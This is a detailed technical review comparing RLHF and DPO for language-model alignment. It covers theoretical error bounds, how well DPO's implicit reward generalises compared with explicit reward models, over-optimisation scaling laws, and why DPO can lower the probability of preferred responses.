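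A better fit to the comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shi and colleagues work out which errors matter, assuming that the policy can express every reward the reward model can. Training would ideally minimize the squared error in the reward gaps between responses that the finished policy would write. Standard RLHF and DPO instead fit the response pairs in the dataset, which may be quite different from what that policy would write.

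Another example from the same paper shows that a more expressive reward model can make RLHF worse than DPO. The reward model learns rewards of 2, 2 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0, so RLHF moves a restricted policy further than it should, but the difference in score is only about 0.000005. The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish that they matter in practice.

Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO even if the reward model and the policy have the same limitation. In an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, RLHF and ordinary DPO both give the best response a probability of about 59%, while online DPO reaches 87%, the most the policy's cap allows. But online DPO gets true preferences for its new samples, while RLHF gets no new comparisons. The improvement comes from this additional data, since ordinary DPO also lacks a separate reward model and does no better than RLHF.

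### Which model is more likely to be too weak?

Like Swamy and colleagues, Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder target to represent than a reward model of the same size, because its token probabilities must reflect the value of possible continuations. They express this value with a function q, which applies to a token after a particular prefix (the prompt and the tokens so far). The best policy satisfies

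π(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) · exp( q(token | prefix) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". For the last token of a response, q is the true reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

q(token | prefix) = β log( average of exp( q(next token) / β ) )

with the next token drawn from the reference policy. The result lies between the average value of the continuations and the value of the best one. It is close to the average when β is large and moves towards the best as β shrinks.

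Suppose a response can begin in two ways, and its reward is 1 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The reference policy ends well 10% of the time after one opening and 50% of the time after the other. The values of the two openings are then 0.16 and 0.62 at β = 1, and 0.77 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A reward model only has to learn that good endings are worth 1 and bad endings 0, while a DPO policy has to encode values that change with β and the reference policy, even when people's preferences stay the same.

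This makes the policy more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. Shi and colleagues suggest that it also explains why developers can get acceptable results from a small reward model but not from a very small policy.

RLHF's finished policy also has to encode the values of openings, but it can learn them by generating as many continuations as the compute budget allows and having the reward model score them, without further human comparisons. DPO has to infer these values from the recorded comparisons. The token-level argument therefore concerns estimation error at least as much as approximation error.

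### What changes when comparisons are limited?

Shi and colleagues find no difference in how much data the two methods need when rewards and log-probabilities are linear in the same features of a whole response. They therefore construct a task where token order matters.

Each response has two tokens, and d features describe the first one. Only k of them affect the reward for that token, so the reward is sparse. But the first token also affects how good the second is likely to be, and Shi and colleagues design the task so that this effect depends on all d features. A reward model can score the two tokens separately and needs only k nonzero weights for the first. A DPO policy has to include the expected value of the second token when it chooses the first, so it generally needs all d weights.

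They measure the mean squared error in the reward gaps between compared responses. The table gives their bounds for d = 1,000 and k = 20, where n is the number of comparisons. The bounds leave out constants, so the figures show how the error scales but not its actual size.

| Method | Bound on squared error | n = 100,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning with at most k nonzero weights | k log d / n | 0.0014 | 0.000014 |
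| Reward learning with a penalty on large weights | √(k log d / n) | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

Reward learning with at most k nonzero weights has about a seventh of DPO's error at either sample size. Ordinary DPO training can achieve an error of d/n, and with enough data, no other method of training DPO can do better. However, the proof of this lower bound requires n to be at least of order d² log d, or about 7 million comparisons here, so it doesn't rule out a DPO estimator with lower error at 100,000 comparisons.

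The reward-learning method with the smallest error is impractical. Its simplest form would have to try every set of 20 features out of 1,000, more than 10^41 sets in all. The method with a penalty on large weights is efficient, but its bound is worse than DPO's in both columns. That bound falls below d/n only with fewer than about 7,200 comparisons, far too few for the proof of the lower bound on DPO's error to apply. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for any efficient form of reward learning.

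Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. A separate reward model helps in this task only if its training exploits the reward's sparsity. Otherwise, it also has to estimate d unknown weights, and its error scales as d/n, like DPO's. Large neural networks may tend towards simple solutions by themselves, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

Reward models may also be less sparse in practice than the table assumes. Shi and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, rather than 2%. With 1,000 features, this would reduce the advantage from seven times to between two and three and a half times.

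The evidence that RLHF produces a better final policy is weaker still. Shi and colleagues bound how much score each method's policy loses, but their only bound for RLHF is an upper bound, which shrinks more slowly with n than DPO's lower bound. If all the unspecified constants were 1, the bounds would guarantee RLHF a better policy only between about 6.9 and 7.2 million comparisons. The lower bound also depends on a vocabulary and reference policy chosen to make DPO's errors hurt its policy's score.

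Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their main theorems don't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to hold. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train a policy with a reward model, cites their result as motivation but calls it "deliberately stylized". It explicitly avoids claiming that reward models always do better, although that claim would help its case.

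*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO when people's choices don't follow the assumed preference model. In simulations with 500 comparisons, RLHF's advantage over DPO grew with the mismatch if the reward model was large enough. With a smaller reward model, both methods got worse by similar amounts. This fits the view that RLHF's advantage depends on a capable reward model, but 500 comparisons is a very small dataset.

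### Why do Nika and colleagues favour DPO?

Nika and colleagues favour DPO when only the reward model is too weak because, under their bounds, tuning β can shrink DPO's approximation error but not RLHF's. They assume that the best penalised policy is log-linear and that the policy's features can express every reward that the reward model's features can.

RLHF's extra term is 2ε, where ε is the largest error of the best linear reward. Rewards in the analysis lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.05 would allow a permanent loss of up to 0.1. DPO's extra term is also at most 2ε. It shrinks to zero if the developer lowers β in proportion to 1/√n and the divergence between the best log-linear policy and the ideal penalised policy stays bounded.

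For example, with 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the best β is √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1. With 10 million comparisons, it is 0.01. At these settings, DPO's estimation error is of the same order as that of an RLHF reward model with 1,000 features, so the only remaining difference is RLHF's permanent approximation error.

Taken literally, though, the assumption that the best penalised policy is log-linear means that the policy class already contains that policy, so DPO's extra term is zero from the start. If the assumption is false, DPO has an approximation error of its own. Also, 2ε is only an upper limit on RLHF's loss. Shi and colleagues' example with A, B and C is better evidence that a weak reward model can cause a real and lasting loss.

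The two papers also measure performance differently. Nika and colleagues compare the trained policy's true reward with that of the best possible policy. Shi and colleagues also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the example where only the policy is too weak, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on A. By Nika and colleagues' measure, this policy is almost perfect, since its average reward is nearly 1. By Shi and colleagues' measure, it scores 0.89 out of a possible 0.96, because putting nearly all the probability on one response brings a larger penalty than dividing it between A and B.

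The choice of measure also determines whether DPO can benefit from a lower β. Nika and colleagues treat β as a setting the developer can adjust to get more reward. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of the goal, so changing β changes which policy counts as best. A developer who uses the penalty only to keep training stable may prefer Nika and colleagues' measure, while one who wants the model to stay close to the reference policy for its own sake has more reason to use Shi and colleagues' measure.

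When the numbers of reward and policy features both equal d and β is fixed, Nika and colleagues' bound on estimation error is smaller for DPO only if the number of comparisons, n, exceeds roughly d/β². For 1,000 features and β = 0.1, this is again 100,000 comparisons. They think large language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, in which case RLHF has the smaller estimation error.

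### Do experiments match the theory?

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and responses labeled for quality and safety. Another GPT-2-large model, trained to score harmlessness, supplied the "true" reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used 10,000 prompts for training and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

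RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. DPO also did better when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being less expressive than the policy. With neither model weakened, RLHF came to outperform DPO as they increased the multiplier on the true reward from 0.4 to 4. Both methods have the same best policy in this case, so the difference reflects optimisation error. According to their analysis, online DPO's updates can stray from the shared objective when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

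These experiments used nonstandard versions of both methods. The DPO runs were online, with fresh samples and exact preference probabilities calculated from the true reward, and the RLHF runs used a regression loss instead of PPO. When the reward model was weak, DPO could still use the true reward for every new pair, while RLHF had to rely on a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. This better information, rather than the lack of a separate reward model, may explain why DPO performed better.

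In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues tested how much data each method needs. They trained one copy of the model with DPO and another as a reward model, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons labelled for either overall quality or safety. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

This result agrees with the direction of their theory, but the reward model had no sparsity constraint, so the experiment doesn't test the mechanism in the theorem. They also didn't train a policy with the reward model, so we don't know whether RLHF would have produced better responses. Tuning could also explain the result. Both models used a learning rate of 0.0001, 200 times the rate in the online DPO experiments, and Shi and colleagues say they didn't tune these settings extensively.

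The results for the four cases are hard to extend to large models. Freezing half of a small network deliberately limits what it can express, whereas a fully trained model with hundreds of billions of parameters might have little approximation error of this kind. The token-level argument applies at any size, so large models may also learn a reward from fewer comparisons than a DPO policy needs. But neither the two-token theorem nor the GPT-2 experiments show how large the difference would be.

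Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and cite larger studies in support. They also attribute DPO's early success against PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' paper to a weak reward model, which was initialised from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. This can't be the whole explanation, because in that paper's sentiment experiment DPO also beat a version of PPO that optimised the true reward directly.

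## Does the implicit reward judge new responses as well as a separate reward model?

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a DPO-trained model's implicit reward on preference data held out from training. For each prompt, they compute the implicit reward of two responses and check whether the one people preferred scores higher. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The term β log Z(x) cancels as before, and β only rescales the scores, so neither affects the accuracy.

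The same test can be applied to an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons. Comparing the two results bears directly on the approximation-error claim because it leaves out PPO, the critic and fresh samples, and measures only how well each reward captures people's preferences. If a separate reward model introduces an error that DPO avoids, the implicit reward should be more accurate. When the implicit reward ranks two responses wrongly, it also means that training shifted their relative probability under the policy in the wrong direction.

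Accuracy on new comparisons reflects approximation, estimation and optimisation error together, so a low score isn't enough to show that a model can't represent people's preferences.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported initial results suggesting that DPO policies generalise about as well as PPO policies, but they called for a more comprehensive study. Some later papers treat the question as settled. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) contrasts explicit reward models, which "suffer from distributional shift", with an implicit reward that stays "inherently aligned with the policy". The implicit reward is aligned with the policy by definition, but that doesn't make it accurate for unfamiliar responses.

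### The first comparisons

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that scored DPO models alongside explicit reward models, gave early evidence that the implicit reward may be less accurate. The 70-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 2 scored a respectable 76.1, but the best explicit model scored 89.0 with only 8 billion parameters. On older test sets of human preferences, the three Tülu 2 DPO models scored between 47.7% and 52.8%, about chance, while the leading explicit models scored more than 70%. However, these models differed in their base models and training data, and some of the explicit ones had trained on the same older datasets.

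Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed most of these differences. They trained both kinds of reward from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, using one dataset at a time (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or Anthropic's HH-RLHF). For each kind, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on unused UltraFeedback comparisons. They then tested each on unused comparisons from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

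Averaging their nine combinations of model and training set gives these accuracies:

| Test comparisons | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| From the training dataset | 76.7% | 76.6% |
| From other datasets | 63.5% | 66.3% |

Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward and the explicit reward model were about equally accurate on data like their training data, where the explicit model did better in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. For example, when Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, its implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on that dataset (75.3% to 71.7%) but less accurate on the other five (66.3% to 68.3%).

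Other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had judged. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but took new responses from a Llama 3 model and had GPT-4 choose the better one. The explicit reward model did better in both cases.

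In the breakdown by dataset for Gemma-2B, however, the implicit reward scored higher than the separate reward model on four of the fifteen tests on unfamiliar data, though never by much more than a point. It also scored higher on RewardBench after training on Chatbot Arena, at 60.1% compared with 56.3%, but scored more than five points lower after training on either of the other two datasets.

These results count against the argument by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that DPO avoids the need for a reward model to generalise. DPO's implicit reward also has to generalise, and in these experiments it usually generalised slightly worse than a separate reward model.

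### The same model, data and loss

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the gap, which Swamy and colleagues had also observed. They trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so the two differed only in how the reward was computed. They set β to 0.01 for the implicit reward.

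They used six models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated each run with three random seeds. In one set of runs, they trained the models on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. For testing, they took 200 other UltraFeedback comparisons and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every response or translate it into French or Spanish. A second model checked the 400 paraphrases and flagged nine as possibly changing the meaning. They also tested the rewards on mathematics and code to see how well they carried over to new subjects. In another set of runs, they trained the models on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

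| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
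| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards perform worse than explicit reward models when the wording changes, but as well or better when the subject changes. The clearest example comes from the mathematics runs, where both kinds of reward were almost perfect on new RewardMATH comparisons. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, the explicit model remained almost perfect, while the implicit reward fell to chance.

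The chat results support the conclusion less clearly than the averages suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. The implicit reward was less accurate on reworded responses mainly because it was already ten points behind on the original ones. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the same cause, arguing that new UltraFeedback responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

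Both the implicit and explicit models got more than 99.3% of the training comparisons right, so the gap arose in how they generalized to new text. This looks more like estimation error than approximation error, and the amount of training data fits that reading. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, and their explicit models led by zero to three points on new ones, compared with more than ten here. But the two papers also used different models and settings, so the amount of data may not be the whole reason for the smaller gap.

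### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

An explicit reward model turns the whole response into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Razin and colleagues hold the representations fixed and work out how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of a new response. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

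h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

where h is the hidden representation and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. A new response therefore gains reward if its representation lines up better with the chosen response than with the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either.

An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, which must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token. The reference policy gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 40% each, and "certainly" and "nope" 10% each. People prefer "yes" to "no", and DPO training raises the network's raw score for "yes" by 1 and lowers its score for "no" by 1. The probabilities become 75.8% for "yes", 10.3% for "no" and 7.0% for each of the other two. "Certainly" means the same as "yes", yet its implicit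 reward has fallen by exactly as much as that of "nope", so training has not taught the model which of those two is better. A separate reward model would rank them correctly if its representations placed "certainly" near "yes" and "nope" near "no".

Razin and colleagues prove that whenever responses are one token long and representations are fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, no matter how long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad.

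With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Its formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses, and weights each comparison by how similar the preceding text is. Where the tokens match, training moves the reward in the expected direction, but where they differ and either could plausibly replace the other, it can move the reward in the opposite direction. For example, making "yes" more likely after one opening can make "certainly" less likely after a similar opening, and making "no" less likely can make "nope" more likely.

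An experiment with real networks produced this reversal. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training always favoured agreement, for example "In my view, the answer is yes" over "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward learned to rank such pairs perfectly. When the answers were reworded, as in "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward not really", explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but implicit rewards got only about 2% right. This is an extreme case, because 50 passes over 80 prompts with a handful of fixed answers make it easy to learn the wording instead of the meaning. But training could change all the networks' weights, so the effect doesn't depend on the fixed representations assumed in the proof.

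Razin and colleagues also tested other differences between the two kinds of reward, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The pattern held when they gave the explicit model the average representation of all the tokens instead of the last token's, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward. Across all six models, they also asked the language model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After UltraFeedback training, this reward was right on 71.4% of new comparisons, much closer to the explicit model's accuracy than to the implicit reward's. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities at all.

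### Is it because writing is harder than judging?

Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both suggest that DPO is at a disadvantage because a policy has to generate good responses, while a reward model only has to recognise them. Razin and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the accuracy gap, because an implicit reward can judge responses well even if the policy can't generate good ones.

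A response can have a high implicit reward because training made it much more likely, yet still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference policy has a one in a trillion chance of writing a correct solution. With β = 0.01, giving every correct solution an implicit reward 0.1 higher than every incorrect one requires multiplying its probability relative to incorrect solutions by e^10, or about 22,000. The policy would then judge every pair correctly, but its chance of writing a correct solution would still be about one in 45 million. By the general theorem, judging every pair correctly with a reward gap of δ requires raising the probability of correct responses by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

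The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid and an invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When they asked the same DPO-trained model to write a route for each network, it produced no valid ones.

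This is strong evidence against the simple version of the explanation. It doesn't refute Shi and colleagues' narrower argument about how many comparisons a policy needs, since the theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists and the experiment covers a single artificial task. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why DPO and RLHF produce policies of different quality, but they object to using it to explain the difference in accuracy.

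### When does the implicit reward do better?

The clearest counterexample is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark pairs a correct response with one that contains a subtle error, and varies the length and formatting so that a judge can't rely on style. *RM-Bench* compares the average accuracy of DPO models and explicit reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, trained on the same four preference datasets.

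| Training dataset | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model in all four comparisons, by two to five points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy explains the advantage, because accuracy dropped sharply when they left it out. But DPO trains the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, so the policy's probability alone isn't meant to predict people's choices. The drop shows that a DPO judge needs its reference policy, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model.

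On a newer benchmark, by contrast, an explicit reward model did better than a DPO model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and offers four responses, only one of which fits. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model chose the fitting response over another 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model of the same size. When picking the best of all four, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%. The two models share a base model, but Zhou and Li don't say whether both were trained on the same comparisons.

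The type of question may explain some of this disagreement. Mathematics, code and safety make up three of the four equally weighted parts of RM-Bench. Razin and colleagues also found that chat-trained implicit rewards did well on mathematics and code. In RMGAP, even the answers to mathematics problems are all correct and differ only in style. An implicit reward might therefore be better at spotting errors than at matching a style.

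There is little evidence for such a rule, though. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the reverse, but with far fewer comparisons. RewardBench's mathematics section also pairs reference solutions with wrong answers written by a model, so a judge might tell them apart by style without checking the mathematics.

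Because implicit rewards are sums over tokens, they can score each step of a response without anyone labelling the steps, a practical advantage that accuracy on whole responses doesn't measure. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes this as a scalable alternative to collecting such labels, but warns that token-level implicit rewards often generalise poorly and give a noisy training signal.

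### Does a better judge produce a better policy?

Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. After ordinary DPO, the model wrote eight responses to each new prompt and was trained on the best and worst of them, as scored by either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following that adjusts for length, the model's win rate against GPT-4 was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds of training raised it to 13.9% with explicit labels and 11.1% with implicit ones. The more accurate reward produced the better policy here, but the experiment used only one small model.

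A larger study, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), found a much looser link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of policies trained against it with PPO. The researchers first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model, and accuracy on their benchmark predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The benefit levelled off beyond a modest level of accuracy, and reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark led to similarly good policies, in line with an earlier finding by Ivison and colleagues. A three-point gap between an implicit and an explicit reward could therefore easily make no difference to the policy after PPO training.

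Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but by tiny margins gives reinforcement learning little signal, because responses earn nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues found larger margins for explicit reward models in every category they tested, after adjusting for scale. Larger margins could help RLHF even where the two kinds of reward are equally accurate.

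Some highly accurate reward models failed badly in PPO. Malik and colleagues found that policies often gained little when the reward model and the policy started from different models, such as a Llama Instruct reward model training a Tülu policy. Results also suffered when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. They call high accuracy a prerequisite for good RLHF training but "not sufficient". Ordinary DPO can't have a mismatch between reward and policy, because its reward is implicit in the policy.

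## Does DPO stop reward errors from being amplified in training?

DPO doesn't stop training from amplifying reward errors. Researchers have seen response quality rise and then fall during DPO training, much as it does when PPO optimises a learned reward for too long. DPO removes one cause of this failure, because no reward model scores new responses during training. But the policy can still shift probability towards responses that nobody has compared, and nothing in the DPO loss corrects this.

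### Over-optimisation in RLHF

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they have to judge the policy's responses repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the language model's responses.

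The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score under PPO followed

gold score = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the size and training data of the proxy. For best-of-N sampling, in which the proxy picks the best of N responses and no training takes place, the formula was d · (a − b·d). Gao and colleagues worked out the second formula from values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

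The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. A policy has therefore lost everything it gained once its KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score. Policy size mattered much less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the gold score no higher than stopping training early would have, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. This matters for DPO because the KL penalty is the only protection against over-optimisation that DPO keeps from RLHF.

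### The same pattern under DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for over-optimisation in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Besides DPO, they tested IPO and SLiC, which also train on the gap in implicit reward between the chosen and the rejected response. IPO penalises the model when the gap differs from a fixed target, and SLiC stops training the model to widen the gap once it is large enough.

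They ran every combination of method and model size with seven values of β, where a smaller β gives a larger KL budget. At four points during training and again at the end, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

For all three methods, win rates rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with large KL budgets often did best after a quarter of the comparisons and then got worse while the divergence kept growing. Each run went through the data only once, so repeated training on the same comparisons can't explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter models showed signs of over-optimisation almost at once. The largest models over-optimised less, and with IPO the largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised when the researchers trained a Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's HH dialogue data.

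The effect of model size here is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues. They found that a larger policy over-optimised about as much as a smaller one, but that the size of the reward model mattered, and in DPO the policy is the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the PPO formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The fit therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows, but it doesn't show that DPO follows the same law as PPO. It also can't show which method over-optimises more, because the study included no PPO runs. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence for such comparisons, since PPO needs far more of it than best-of-N for the same improvement.

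Developers can't easily predict the decline. In the summarisation runs, the win rate had little relation to either the DPO loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, had the same difficulty with newer models. Their DPO models' win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for the first few passes through the data, then dropped sharply. Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't produce the best model.

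### How it can happen without a reward model

In RLHF, an error in the reward becomes an error in the policy only when the second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the policy on that reward. DPO's implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities, so an error in the reward is already an error in the policy. DPO doesn't search for overrated responses as PPO does, but any response that its implicit reward overrates automatically gains probability.

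The comparisons also leave most of the implicit reward undetermined. The loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in each pair, so both can lose probability to a third without changing the loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, where people have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes those two equally likely, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and puts 98% on the response nobody has judged.

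The researchers then trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, as a simplified model of writing a response token by token. They first trained it to imitate three paths, then trained it on a single preference comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were not in the data, and repeated DPO runs moved it to different paths. The experiment deliberately used extremely little data, but real preference datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

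### Why preferred responses become less likely

Several research groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. This is not necessarily a failure, because developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO begins. The average implicit reward of those responses is then roughly −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved while the preferred responses became less likely, and declined only after their probability had fallen further.

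A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be what the developer wants. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the best response is missing from the data. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the second blends the features of the first and third, and people have compared only the first and second. (The paper prints the rewards in reverse order, which would make the missing response the worst.) A model whose rewards are linear in the features can learn from these comparisons that the third response is better still. If the three start out equally likely and β is 1, the ideal policy gives the third a probability of 98.9% and cuts that of the second, which people preferred, from 33.3% to 1.1%.

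In a simulation with 100 responses, both DPO and a reinforcement learning method extrapolated correctly in this way. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that each comparison gave information only about the responses being compared. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, even though it had no information about their quality.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can shift probability from the preferred response to responses with the opposite meaning. In their simplest experiment, they gave a model one statement, asked whether it agreed, and used DPO to train it to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B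 to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and made "No" and "Never" more likely.

These results rule out several proposed explanations, such as conflicts between training examples or between the tokens of a long response. There was only one example and one token. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model represents words. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. DPO training moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share.

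Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), so a step in this direction moves the state away from both negation and emphasis. It changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. Training also adjusts the word vectors themselves, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

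For longer responses, the same analysis yields a similarity score for each pair of responses, calculated from the model's internal states. To test the score, the researchers picked groups of 512 comparisons from UltraFeedback with low, middling and high scores and trained a model on each group. The preferred responses fell further in probability when scores were higher, but rose in the group with the lowest scores. A measure of how many characters or words the two responses share didn't predict the fall.

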